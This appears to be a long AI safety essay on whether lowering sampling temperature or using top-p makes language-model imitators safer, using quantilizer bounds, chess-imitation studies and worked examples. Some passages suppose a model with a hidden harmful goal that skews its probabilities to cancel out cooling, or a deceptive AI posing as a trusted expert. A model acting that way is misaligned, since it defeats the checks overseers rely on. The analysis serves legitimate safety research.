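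They also tested both agents on a grid of 25 squares, where one square appeared to be worth 1 per step but was truly worth nothing. With four good squares, each truly worth 0.9, the softmax agent averaged a true reward of 0.11, while the quantilizers averaged 0.67 to 0.77. Cooling an imitator has a different bias. Its starting weights are the model's probabilities, so splitting an outcome among many actions makes each action less likely, which puts that outcome at a disadvantage under cooling, as with the seven days of the week in Stewart's example.

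### The model is not the people it copies

All of these ratios compare the cooled sampler with the model. A comparison with people also has to include the model's errors, so each ratio is multiplied by the density ratio between the model and people. If the model recommends wheat 1.2 times as often as people do, and cooling raises that by a factor of 1.35, the sampler recommends wheat 1.62 times as often as people do. If people never recommend the invasive grass but the model sometimes does, the ratio is infinite at T = 1 and at every lower temperature above zero.

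Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a similar point about KL divergence in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the model gives it a tiny probability. The person's divergence from the model is then tiny. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person. Training can usually make only the person's divergence from the model small, because it penalizes a model severely for ruling out something people do, but only slightly for giving a little probability to something they never do. Cohen and colleagues argue that in an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor has to leave some probability on such actions because there isn't enough evidence to rule them out.

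### Top-p as a quantilizer

When top-p keeps a set of tokens with total probability m, it divides each of their probabilities by m, as defined in *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022). Each kept token therefore has a density ratio of 1/m, and each dropped token has a ratio of zero. A quantilizer does the same when its proxy is the token's likelihood and q = m.

Top-p differs from a quantilizer with q = p only at the last token kept. The quantilizer may include just part of that token's probability, while top-p includes all of it, so m is usually a little larger than p. In the soup example, a 0.75-quantilizer gives "good" 66.7%, and top-p at 0.75 gives it 62.5%. The worst-case ratio is 1.33 for the quantilizer and 1.25 for top-p, so top-p's guarantee is slightly stronger.

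In the farming example, top-p at 0.95 removes only the grass. The three remaining crops have a total probability of 99.9%, so the largest density ratio is 1.001 and the bound barely changes. Cooling to T = 0.5 instead leaves the grass with a small probability and makes wheat 35% more likely.

Top-p can satisfy the bound on cost and still remove harmless tokens. For the prompt "My name", *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) reports that the language model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. Top-p at 0.95 then keeps only "is", with a density ratio of just 1.04, although "was" would also be a sensible continuation.

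The guarantee doesn't depend on how the tokens are ranked, either. Any rule that keeps a set of tokens with total probability m and rescales them has a largest ratio of new to original probability of 1/m. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such rule, typical sampling, which keeps tokens whose log-probability is close to the average and can leave out the most likely token. If the sets kept by typical sampling and top-p have the same total probability, both methods have the same limit on hidden cost.

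Applying temperature before top-p compounds the two effects. In the soup example, top-p at 0.65 alone gives a largest ratio of 1.25, and cooling to T = 0.5 alone gives 1.32. Together they leave only "good", with a ratio of 2, the same as greedy decoding.

### The bound over many choices

MIRI's post mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the reason applies to temperature as well. When a sampler makes several independent choices, the density ratio of the whole sequence is the product of the ratios for each choice. Suppose the imitator advises 100 farms, one after another:

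| Temperature | Largest ratio for one farm | Largest ratio for 100 farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | about 100 |
| 0.7 | 1.17 | about 7 million |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | about 10^13 |
| near 0 | 1.67 | about 10^22 |

Top-p has the same problem. At 0.95 it allows a ratio of up to 1/0.95, or about 1.05, per token, which compounds to about 10^22 over 1,000 tokens. A sampler reaches that bound only if the kept set has a total probability of exactly 0.95 at every step. In the farming example, where top-p keeps 99.9% of the probability, the largest ratio over 100 farms is 1.11.

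These worst cases require all the harm to lie in a single sequence, which at T = 0.5 is wheat for all 100 farms. The probability of that sequence rises from about 7 in 10^23 to about 7 in 10 billion, which is still so low that the harm would have to be astronomically large to matter.

Cooling also greatly increases the expected harm from a less extreme, more plausible outcome. Suppose a crop disease spreads through the region if at least 80 of the 100 farms plant wheat. The probability of this is about 1 in 61,000 at T = 1 and 65% at T = 0.5. The expected harm from the disease rises about 40,000-fold, although no farm receives unusual advice and each is only 1.35 times as likely to be told "wheat". The KL divergence of the cooled sampler for all 100 farms is 10.7 nats, which corresponds to a similar factor of about 44,000.

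For text, where each choice depends on earlier ones, the most likely text doesn't always have the largest density ratio. In the earlier example where greedy decoding missed the mode, the text it produced had a density ratio of 5. Always producing the mode would have given a ratio of 2.8.

Length causes this problem because the sampler departs from the model at every step. Selecting among whole outputs can avoid it. Suppose a developer draws ten complete texts at T = 1 and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. A text can be kept only if it is drawn at least once, and the chance of that is at most ten times its probability under the model. The largest density ratio is therefore at most 10, whether the texts have 20 tokens or 20,000. This method still favours likely texts, but the developer chooses the limit in advance, whereas sampling at T = 0.5 has no such fixed limit.

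### Costs that add up choice by choice

The disease is harmful because of a pattern across many farms. Other harms add up farm by farm. Suppose each wheat field leaks the same amount of fertilizer into a river and the other crops leak none. At T = 0.5, the expected leak from each farm rises by 35%, and so does the expected total, whether there are 100 farms or a million.

In general, suppose the total cost is the sum of a cost at each step, which depends only on that step's situation and action. The expected total is then the sum of the expected costs at each step. Let R be the largest density ratio for any single choice. If the cooled sampler encounters each situation as often as the plain one does, its expected cost at each step is at most R times the plain sampler's, so its expected total cost is also at most R times as large. The ratios don't multiply across steps because no part of the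 cost depends on several choices at once.

The condition about situations is essential. Laidlaw and colleagues describe behaviour by its occupancy measure, which records how often an agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. An agent's average reward is the sum of the reward for each situation-action pair times that pair's frequency. The ratio between two agents' frequencies for a pair is the ratio of how often they reach the situation, times the ratio of how often they take the action once there. Lowering the temperature puts a small limit on only the second of these ratios.

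Suppose the imitator now advises a single farm every year, and ten years of wheat in a row exhaust the soil. Each poor harvest after that adds to the total loss. The chance that the first ten years are all wheat is 0.6% at T = 1 and 12% at T = 0.5, so the cooled imitator is 20 times as likely to have exhausted the soil by then.

Other people can also change the situations a copy faces. The customs officer in the earlier example lets 60 of every 100 smuggled parcels through, and a copy at T = 0.5 lets about 69 through. If smugglers notice and send ten times as many, about 690 get through where 60 did before, even though the density ratio for leaving a parcel closed is still only 1.15.

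Laidlaw and colleagues found that this distinction matters when training agents on a proxy. In RLHF and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, they compared penalties on changes in an agent's choice of actions with penalties on changes in its occupancy measure. Penalizing changes in occupancy led to a higher true reward in every setting. In some settings, they had difficulty tuning the action penalty to prevent exploitation of the proxy while still allowing much improvement.

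*Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, an Alignment Forum post, extends the quantilizer to problems of this kind, where an agent moves among a finite number of situations. The quantilizer's unknown cost function becomes an unknown penalty at each step. The agent chooses a policy for the whole problem, so it can account for where its actions lead, whereas a cooled sampler does no such planning. The post gives an algorithm that finds such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

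A language model's situation at each step is the prompt and the text so far. When a model answers unrelated questions from many users, its earlier answers mostly don't affect what the next user asks, so harm adds up across conversations but doesn't compound. Harm can compound within one long answer, because the sampler wrote most of the text it is continuing.

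## The case that cooler sampling improves on the people copied

A limit on extra harm treats human behaviour as the standard, but people make mistakes, and a faithful copy makes them just as often. A cooled sampler may do better than the people it copies if the behaviour it drops is mostly error. One argument compares lowering the temperature to taking a majority vote among the people in the training data. Another treats each human choice as a noisy attempt to get something the person values, and cooling as a way to reduce the noise.

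### A vote among the people in the data

Suppose ten chess players face the same position. Each plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular blunder, which is different for each player. A model that learns from all ten assigns a probability of 40% to the best move and 6% to each blunder. At T = 1, it plays the best move as often as the players do. At T = 0.5, this rises to 82%, and it approaches 100% as T approaches 0. The blunders are more likely in total, but their probability is split ten ways, so each is less likely than the best move, which all the players sometimes find.

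*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when this happens. It defines a model as transcending its demonstrators if the model's average score is higher than the best demonstrator's. In the paper's setting, each demonstrator supplies an equal share of the data for every situation, so a perfect imitator's probabilities are the average of the demonstrators' probabilities. At T = 1, the imitator's score is therefore the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best one.

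Lowering the temperature can remove this ceiling. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that sampling at every sufficiently low temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if always choosing the most likely action does. The most likely action is the one that wins when each demonstrator divides one vote among the actions in proportion to their probability of choosing each. Cooling can also help with only one demonstrator. If a person knows the right move but sometimes plays a random one, the right move is still the most likely, so cooling recovers it.

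University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), a set of lecture notes on modelling chess players, has a thought experiment about such a vote. Suppose a weak player has a 5% chance of making a losing blunder on each move, and so a 79% chance of making at least one over 30 moves. If 1,000 such players vote on every move, about 50 of them blunder each time and the other 950 outvote them. The notes also give some evidence that weak players agree on good moves. In several hundred positions with at least five nearly equal options, players rated below 1550 chose the computer's favourite more often than any other move.

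### Chess strength by temperature

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to continue the written record of a game one character at a time, without seeing the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its levels.

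At T = 0.001, which is almost greedy, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of about 1500. They beat their training limits only at low temperatures. The 1500 model did not beat its limit at any temperature.

The researchers then took positions from 100 games played by the 1000 model and used Stockfish to judge the moves it would make at different temperatures:

| Temperature | Plays Stockfish's top move | Plays one of its top five | Average chance of winning |
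|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 56.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 66.9% | 40.0% |

Cooler sampling improves winning chances by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that cooling helps mainly by avoiding mistakes at a few critical moments. Even so, the near-greedy model missed Stockfish's top move about 70% of the time. Some of its rating gain could also have come from fewer notation errors, because a model lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts.

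The 1500 model's failure fits the theory too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a noisy 1500-rated player, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a noisy 2000-rated one. In common positions, moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. *UniMaia* (2026), which presents another model of human play, also finds that stronger players' games are more predictable. As players improve, there seems to be less random error for a vote to remove.

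Games against people also suggest that cooler sampling improves play. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, an imitator that takes the players' ratings as an input. When Allie sampled at T = 1 and imitated players of its opponent's strength, it had a performance rating of 1134 against opponents rated 1100. Greedy Allie had a performance rating of 1799 against opponents at that level, but it was imitating 2500-rated players, so both the temperature and the imitated strength changed.

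Against opponents rated 2500, both versions of Allie were imitating players of about the same strength. The version sampling at T = 1 performed at 2136, and the version using greedy decoding performed at 2260. Cooling probably helped, but Allie still performed well below the players it was imitating. It reached 2528 only when the researchers added a search through possible future moves.

Maia, an older family of chess imitators, has nine models, each trained on players at one rating level from 1100 to 1900. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each model plays above its training level. They compare the weakest, Maia 1100, to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out. Maia 1100's Lichess page shows a rating of 1582 in slow games, and *ChessArena* (2025) gives about 1600. These ratings are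 consistent with a majority vote, but they don't test the effect of temperature because neither is compared with the same model's rating at T = 1. Lichess also rates fast and slow games separately, which could account for part of the gap between Maia 1100's rating and its training level.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say their result comes from removing errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. That is partly reassuring for anyone worried that an imitator could invent dangerous plans. But the cooled 1000 model plays whole games better than anyone it learned from, and the same would apply to harmful skills. If con artists make different mistakes but agree on what works, a cooled copy of them may be better at fraud than any one of them.

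### When people make the same mistake

Suppose instead that all ten players in the first example make the same blunder whenever they miss the best move. They still find the best move 40% of the time, but the model now gives the blunder a probability of 60%. Cooling to T = 0.5 reduces the best move's probability to 31%, and near T = 0 the model almost never plays it. The players are as accurate as before, so a vote's success depends on how their errors are distributed.

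Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the favourable case with invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At T = 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

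Real people's misconceptions often overlap, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that a model can also outperform its sources because people may write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right about 90% of questions in their own field and 10% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 50%. If each wrote nine-tenths of the training text in their own field, a perfect imitator scores 82% at T = 1. The ceiling at T = 1 therefore doesn't hold when people write most in the fields where they are most reliable, and a model can outperform them without cooling.

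Models that imitate chess players show that shared mistakes are common enough to matter. Maia-2 is a single model that predicts the moves of players at any rating level. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a million positions where Maia-2's top move is a blunder when it predicts weak players and the best move when it predicts strong ones. In each position, cooling the predictions for weak players makes the blunder more likely. Jiao and colleagues selected the positions for this pattern, so their number doesn't measure how often a vote goes wrong.

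The model may have the information to play better even when it blunders. Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's final layer, which turns its internal state into move probabilities. When imitating players rated below 1200, the retrained model found the best move in 82.8% of held-out positions of this kind, up from 14.4%. Temperature cannot recover these moves because it never changes which move ranks first.

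Other work on Maia finds shared habits. Anderson and colleagues report that it predicts the exact move in more than a quarter of terrible human blunders, such as losing a queen for nothing. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), Maia models trained on different rating levels chose the same move 65% to 79% of the time. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found most of the known human biases it looked for in Maia's suggestions. For example, Maia suggested fewer moves along the sides of the board than Leela, a much stronger program, but it didn't show the human bias against moving backwards.

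Outside chess, a shared mistake may be dangerous. Cooling can remove a rare error, such as an unusual driver's swerve, while making an error that most drivers make more frequent. If 70% of drivers roll through a particular stop sign, an imitator at T = 0.5 does so 84% of the time, and a greedy one does so every time.

### The noisily rational person

The second argument starts from a standard model of human choice. Suppose people choose action x with probability proportional to exp(k × v(x)), where v(x) is how much they value the action and k is how consistently they choose what they value. At k = 0 they choose at random, and as k grows they choose the best action more and more reliably. A perfect imitator has the same probabilities, so

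p(x) = exp(k × v(x)) ÷ Z

p(x)^(1/T) = exp((k/T) × v(x)) ÷ Z^(1/T)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is the same for every action, so it cancels when the sampler rescales the probabilities. Lowering the temperature to T therefore gives the behaviour of a person with the same values who is 1/T times as consistent.

For example, suppose a cook with k = 1 values three dishes at 3, 2 and 0. The cook makes them 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5% of the time, for an average value of 2.64. An imitator at T = 0.5 makes them 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2% of the time, which raises the average value to 2.87.

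This is a direct reply to the claim that cooling optimizes an unreliable proxy. Under this model, log-likelihood equals k times the demonstrators' values plus a constant, so optimizing one optimizes the other. Tomihari and Sato's covariance result implies that the average value rises with every reduction in temperature. For a single choice of this kind, even greedy decoding is safe by the demonstrators' own standards. Those standards may still be bad, and cooling a model that imitates a thief would make it steal more consistently.

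The lecture notes derive the same formula for chess but report that it doesn't fit how people play. A formula that fits much better is

log(1/pᵢ) = log(1/p₁) × exp(b × lossᵢ),

where p₁ is the probability of the best move, lossᵢ is how much worse move i is, and b is a positive constant. This change alone wouldn't hurt the argument much, because better moves are still more likely than worse ones. But the notes say that this ranking also fails in practice. Weaker players are drawn to moves that look attractive at first, and the final version of the model gives an inferior move the highest probability 10% to 20% of the time. In those cases, cooling favours what caught the players' attention over what would serve them best.

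Habits also affect choices between equally good moves. If the formula were right, people would play two such moves equally often. The notes report that they don't, and correct for this by making the second move on the computer's list about 0.62 times as likely as the first. Cooling would amplify this difference as if it were a preference. The first move is 1.6 times as likely as the second at T = 1, 2.6 times at T = 0.5 and about 130 times at T = 0.1. This is harmless when the moves are equally good, but cooling an imitator could amplify a harmful habit in the same way.

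The derivation also assumes that everyone has the same values. Suppose 60% of customers want a meat dish and 40% want a vegetarian one, and a model that copies their orders can't tell which kind of customer it is ordering for. At T = 0.5, it orders meat 69% of the time. It behaves like a more consistent version of the majority and serves the minority worse than plain sampling does.

### Splitting the vote between wordings

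A chess move has essentially one written form, but advice can be worded in many ways. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. In the training data, 60% of people warn against it, split evenly among three wordings. The other 40% say it is fine, always in the same words.

| Temperature | Each warning | All warnings | "It's fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
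| 0.5 | 14.3% | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

The majority's advice loses because its votes are split three ways. If people choose what to say by its value and then pick one of n wordings at random, the log-likelihood of each wording is

k × value − log n − log Z.

Splitting a meaning's probability evenly among n wordings lowers each wording's log-probability by log n, and cooling penalizes that drop as if it reflected lower value. At temperature T, the meaning's total weight is multiplied by an extra factor of n^(1 − 1/T). With three wordings, this factor is one third at T = 0.5 and about 1 in 20,000 at T = 0.1.

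The table uses sequence-level temperature. With token-level temperature, the result depends on where the wordings diverge. If all three warnings begin with "No" and the other answer begins with "Yes", the first token is "No" with 60% probability and "Yes" with 40%, and cooling to T = 0.5 raises the warnings' combined share to 69%. If each warning begins with a different token, their probability is divided at the first step, and token-level cooling gives the same numbers as the table. Which advice cooling favors may therefore depend on how people begin their sentences.

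To avoid splitting the vote between different wordings of the same answer, developers can draw many answers at T = 1, group those that mean the same thing, and give one from the largest group. This keeps the benefit of a majority vote, but it requires a reliable way to tell which answers agree.

Chess is a favourable test for cooling because it doesn't have this problem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tried language models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. But those answers are mostly short phrases from the passage, so there is little room for different wordings to split the vote.

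### Accurate guesses and faithful copies

A cooled imitator can predict individual people better while describing the group worse. In the soup example, the model predicts that 50% of diners will say "good", 30% "cold" and 20% "salty". Greedy decoding always outputs "good", so it matches half of the diners. Sampling at T = 1 matches only 38% (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), because its random choices don't line up with theirs. But greedy decoding predicts no complaints, while sampling at T = 1 gives the right number on average.

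*Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations* (Namikoshi, Filipowicz and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off on a survey about electric cars. About 4,000 people rated their preference for the cars from 0 to 100, then rated it again after reading short texts in favour of them. The researchers trained versions of the language model Llama 2 to predict each person's ratings from details such as age, income and politics, and tested them on people outside the training data. They used KL divergence to compare the distribution of the model's answers with that of the whole group. For individuals, they used the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of an error and gives extra weight to large ones.

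| Survey question | Sampling | KL divergence for the group | Error for individuals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | Greedy | 0.694 | 31.3 |
| Before reading | T = 1 | 0.063 | 37.9 |
| After reading | Greedy | 0.628 | 33.7 |
| After reading | T = 1 | 0.026 | 37.4 |

These results are for the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters. Greedy decoding had the lowest error for individuals, while sampling at T = 1 matched the group at least ten times as closely by KL divergence. Between these settings, raising the temperature tended to improve the match to the group and worsen the individual predictions.

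Even a perfect model faces this trade-off. If it predicts the average answer for people with a given profile, its mean squared error equals the variance of their answers. If it draws an answer at random from the right distribution, that error doubles, because the draw varies as much as the people do. So a sampler can reproduce a group's distribution of answers exactly and still have a root-mean-square error 41% higher than if it had predicted the average.

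Tests of how well a model predicts people don't show whether its samples are faithful. Chess researchers usually score a model that imitates people by how often its top move matches the person's, which tests greedy decoding, where the model always plays its top move. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that their latest model, Maia-3, matches a record 57.1% of moves. If Maia-3 always played its top move, it would still differ from the person's choice in about 43% of positions, and it would lose the variety in how people play.

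*Improving Diversity in Language Models* draws a similar distinction between precision (the quality of a model's outputs) and recall (how much of the range of good outputs it covers). It explains why lowering the temperature can improve precision, while raising it often fails to improve recall. A model that has learned too narrow a range of human behaviour may therefore stay too narrow at higher temperatures.

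The safety guarantee that an imitator does no more harm than people do on average depends on matching the group's behavior. Cooling removes that guarantee, even when it makes each guess more accurate. Losing it is worth the reduction in mistakes when errors are scattered and the right choice has one common form, but not when the most common answer is wrong.

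## The case that temperature is not the optimization that matters

The two previous arguments agree that temperature matters for safety but disagree about which direction is safer. A third view is that it matters little either way. Its proponents can accept that lowering the temperature optimizes likelihood, but they deny that this kind of optimization makes a goal-seeking system dangerous. The dangerous kind would come from the people the model copies, the way developers trained it, or harmful behaviour already in its training text.

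### Likelihood and consequences

Suppose an office assistant can send a parcel by van or train, and a strike stops the trains. A planner that chooses actions to get the parcel delivered switches to the van. An imitator switches only if its prompt mentions the strike and people who know of a strike tend to write "van". Lowering the temperature strengthens that tendency, but the sampler still doesn't evaluate whether the parcel will arrive. The strike has no effect on the imitator's choice at any temperature if the prompt doesn't mention it.

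The usual fears about goal-seeking systems concern systems that choose actions for their consequences. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable planner has a reason to do both. A token-level sampler instead chooses tokens by their probability. It favours a sentence about avoiding shutdown only if the model already assigns that sentence a high probability, and it will write a likely sentence even if doing so gets it switched off.

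But an action's likelihood can carry information about its consequences, because how often people take an action partly reflects how well they expect it to work. If people are noisily rational, lowering the temperature is exactly equivalent to making them pursue their goals more consistently. The sampler doesn't need to predict consequences because the people it copies have already done so, but it is limited to what they foresaw. A planner can find a way around an obstacle that nobody has met before, whereas lowering the temperature only shifts probability among actions the model could already have sampled.

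Karan and Du write that sequence-level sharpening also has an "implicit bias towards planning for future high likelihood tokens". They think this helps a model reason, because it avoids early tokens that are likely on their own but lead only to unlikely continuations.

The same bias can favour a bad plan. Suppose a support assistant either closes a customer's ticket or investigates it, each with 50% probability. After closing a ticket it always writes the same final line, and after investigating it writes one of ten equally likely reports. Token-level cooling leaves the first choice at 50%. Sequence-level cooling to T = 0.5 raises the chance of closing the ticket to 91%, because the text that follows is more predictable. This method accounts for the likelihood of later text, but not for whether the customer's problem gets solved.

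This lookahead can make the biggest difference early in a text, when a writer usually settles on a plan. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) points out that sequence-level and token-level cooling converge as the text nears its end and agree exactly on the last token. In practice the lookahead is imperfect. Talwar and colleagues found that existing approximations don't sample accurately from the sequence-level distribution with a realistic amount of computation.

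### Optimization upstream and downstream of imitation

If the sampler isn't the source of dangerous optimization, the model might be. Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways an imitator can contain an optimizer. Optimization is downstream of imitation when the model pursues a goal because it is copying someone who does, as when a model that copies chess players tries to win. Optimization is upstream of imitation when the model has its own goal and predicts people because doing so serves that goal, much as a spy might do a clerk's job well to keep access to the building. Christiano expects most real systems to be messier than either extreme.

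Christiano judged the language models of the time to be the downstream kind, because the easiest way to get optimization out of them was to have them imitate a person who was optimizing. It was much harder to construct a case where the model had to solve a difficult problem just to predict what someone would do.

Another researcher in the same discussion expected this to change as models grow. A complete description of a human brain is very complicated. It might be simpler to describe an agent that understands the wider world and can work out a good deal about people from, say, how they evolved. Training that favours simple explanations could then produce such an agent. A third participant objected that simple procedures often take a long time to run, and a network can do only so much computation for each prediction. Both arguments are speculative, and neither involves temperature.

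Even at T = 1, accurate prediction can also require skills that the writers of the text never used. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Suppose many web pages print the code first and the original text after it. The people who made those pages computed the code from the text, but a model that reads from left to right sees the code first and has to reverse the function to predict the text. It might learn to do this if the function is weak enough.

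Lowering the temperature gives little protection against a model that is already optimizing for a goal before sampling. Suppose a model has a harmful goal and would serve it best by acting on it 10% of the time. With two possible actions and T = 0.5, the model can assign the harmful action a probability of 25%, which sampling reduces to 10%. A model that could predict the temperature could cancel its effect in this way. Imitation training would penalize the false 25% only in situations that appeared in the training data.

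Training for results can also have a much larger effect than the sampler. Suppose a model chooses between two plans, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the successful but harmful one from 0.1% to 90%. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 then raises it to 98.8%. Nearly all of the increase came from training, and returning to T = 1 would only lower the probability to 90%.

### A copy that finishes what people start

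Temperature has a larger effect on the downstream kind of optimization. When a model imitates a goal-directed person, lowering the temperature concentrates its output on that person's most typical plan and makes it less likely to abandon the plan halfway.

Suppose a fraud takes 20 steps. A person who has begun it carries out each step with a probability of 90% and otherwise gives up for good. The person finishes 12% of the frauds begun. At T = 0.5, the copy carries out each step with a probability of 98.8%, so it finishes 78% of the frauds it begins. Cooling also changes how often it begins one:

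| Chance that the person begins | Finished at T = 1 | Finished at T = 0.5 | Finished near T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.008% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.95% | 0% |
| 40% | 4.9% | 24% | 0% |
| 60% | 7.3% | 54% | 100% |

Cooling to T = 0.5 makes a finished fraud rarer only if the person begins less than about 12% of the time. If the person begins 40% of the time, and so usually refrains, the same cooling makes a finished fraud five times as likely. A moderately cooled copy has fewer of the lapses and second thoughts that protect others from a person's worse plans.

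This is a serious reply to the claim that temperature hardly matters, particularly for an agent that repeatedly acts on its own earlier outputs, but it doesn't show that temperature is the source of the danger. The fraud came from the person being imitated, and a perfect copy of someone who never begins a fraud won't commit one at any temperature.

### Why Gillen stopped trusting lightly tuned simulators

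Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, once argued in a public talk that reinforcement learning was what made a language model potentially dangerous, a view he later rejected. He had thought that a model trained only to predict text was a simulator, which reproduces whatever kind of writer the context suggests and has no goals of its own. He reasoned that a small amount of further training would leave it close to a simulator, so it would probably stay safe.

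Gillen says the main mistake was failing to consider what a model needs to be useful beyond human level. To get past new obstacles, a system must have some model of why actions lead to outcomes and use it to choose its actions. Gillen still thinks the language models of the time were useful without being goal-directed in this way, but says it was wrong to assume the same would be true of later models capable of doing research.

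Gillen also used to treat the amount of reinforcement learning as a measure of danger. Such training does encourage goal-directed behaviour. But Gillen argues that a model known to be highly capable must contain goal-directed reasoning however its developers produced it, so knowing the amount of reinforcement learning adds little information about the danger. Gillen also stopped thinking of language models as simulators. A true simulation of a person would have that person's goals and so be safe if the person was. But developers aren't trying to build a simulation that stays accurate in every situation, and Gillen expects they never will, because it would sacrifice too much competence.

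One commenter objected that a capable system might take up and drop many goals depending on context, as an imitator does when it copies different people, rather than pursue a single goal everywhere. Gillen replied that this state is unstable, because someone who refuses free money every Tuesday will regret it on Wednesday and try to change. He added that research requires long-term goals, which create the same pressure. Another commenter doubted that being very good at research requires the habit of pushing a goal as far as possible.

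The retraction weakens one part of the third view, since a developer can no longer count on a model being safe just because it has had little reinforcement learning. But it supports the claim about the sampler. If Gillen is right, the reasoning to worry about is inside the model even at T = 1. The retraction is also a problem for the defense of plain sampling as safe copying, because a highly capable model would not be a faithful copy of people.

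### When the starting distribution is unsafe

Even a model that imitates its source faithfully is only as safe as that source. Adam Jermyn's post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes this point about quantilizers, which need a base distribution that people can sample many times without getting a disastrous action. Nobody knows how to write one down. Jermyn considers training a model on human text and then prompting it to describe how a good person would do a task. The model might instead write as someone who isn't good but believes they are, which fits the prompt equally well.

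Prompting a model to write as an extremely capable, good person improves its work but adds risk. The model might write as a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics easier. Quantilizing increases both the capability and the risk. A system that draws many answers and keeps the best may end up with the work of a biologist more capable than any who exists, or of a deceptive AI posing as one. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Quantilizing also requires a lot of compute, since reaching the top thousandth of answers takes about 1,000 draws.

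A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems not built on a model of human behaviour, and needn't be safer than the model itself. The commenter expected the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering to be "pretty unimportant", and thought the greater weakness was that the training distribution itself might not be safe. If so, the exact density ratio of a cooled sampler matters little, because even a tight limit on extra harm doesn't help much when the ordinary level of harm is already unacceptable.

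Jermyn's argument applies only partly to temperature, because cooling takes almost no extra compute and favours typical answers over powerful ones. Suppose that, after Jermyn's prompt, the model assigns a 99% probability to the author being an honest biologist and 1% to it being a deceptive AI, and that both would write the same words until the final step. Until then, cooling can't favour one author over the other. If each would then write one particular instruction, different from the other's, cooling to T = 0.5 cuts the probability of the deceptive AI's instruction from 1% to 0.01%. But if the training text and the prompt make the deceptive AI the likelier author, at 60%, the same cooling raises the probability of its instruction to 69%.

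The prompt can also shift the distribution far more than the temperature does. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) suggests treating models like GPT-3 as quantilizers whose q is the probability that a person would write the prompt. Conditioning on a prompt keeps only the texts that begin with it and makes each of them 1/q times as likely. If a prompt has 20 tokens with a probability of 10% each, q is 10^-20, so even before any change in temperature, the quantilizer guarantee only limits expected harm to 10^20 times the average for all human text.

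This prompt moves the model 46 nats, measured by KL divergence, from its distribution over all text. Cooling a 200-token reply to T = 0.5 adds about 11 nats if every choice resembles the soup example, so the choice of prompt matters more by this measure for a short reply. The effect of cooling grows with every token, though, and equals the prompt's fixed 46 nats after about 800 tokens.

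## Evidence on whether the likeliest outputs are good ones

KL divergence measures how far cooling shifts a model's output distribution, but whether the shift helps depends on how good the likeliest outputs are. In open-ended writing, they are often junk. In mathematics and programming, favouring them moderately has greatly raised accuracy, though favouring them more strongly has sometimes ruined the output.

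### Repetition at the top of GPT-2's ranking

The oldest evidence comes from models far weaker than today's. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues measured the likelihood trap on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They gave the model the first 20 words of a text and had it write 30 more tokens. A pool of 146 crowdworkers used a five-point scale to rate 100 continuations chosen to cover a wide range of likelihoods.

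Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's ordinary samples lay beyond that point. Three continuations of a complaint about a company's phone menu show the pattern:

| Continuation | Log-likelihood | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of random names and letters | −229 | 0.05% |
| A sensible next sentence | −86 | 5.7% |
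| The prompt again, word for word | −23 | 46% |

The last column is the geometric mean over 30 tokens, which is about 14% at the turning point. The 100 continuations came from many prompts, some more predictable than others, so −58 is an average and not a threshold for every prompt. It would also differ for longer texts.

Sequence-level cooling can make a region dominate even if it contains under 0.5% of the samples. The repeated prompt is 63 nats more likely than the sensible sentence. At T = 0.9, cooling makes the repetition about 1,100 times more common relative to the sensible sentence than at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the factor is more than 10^27.

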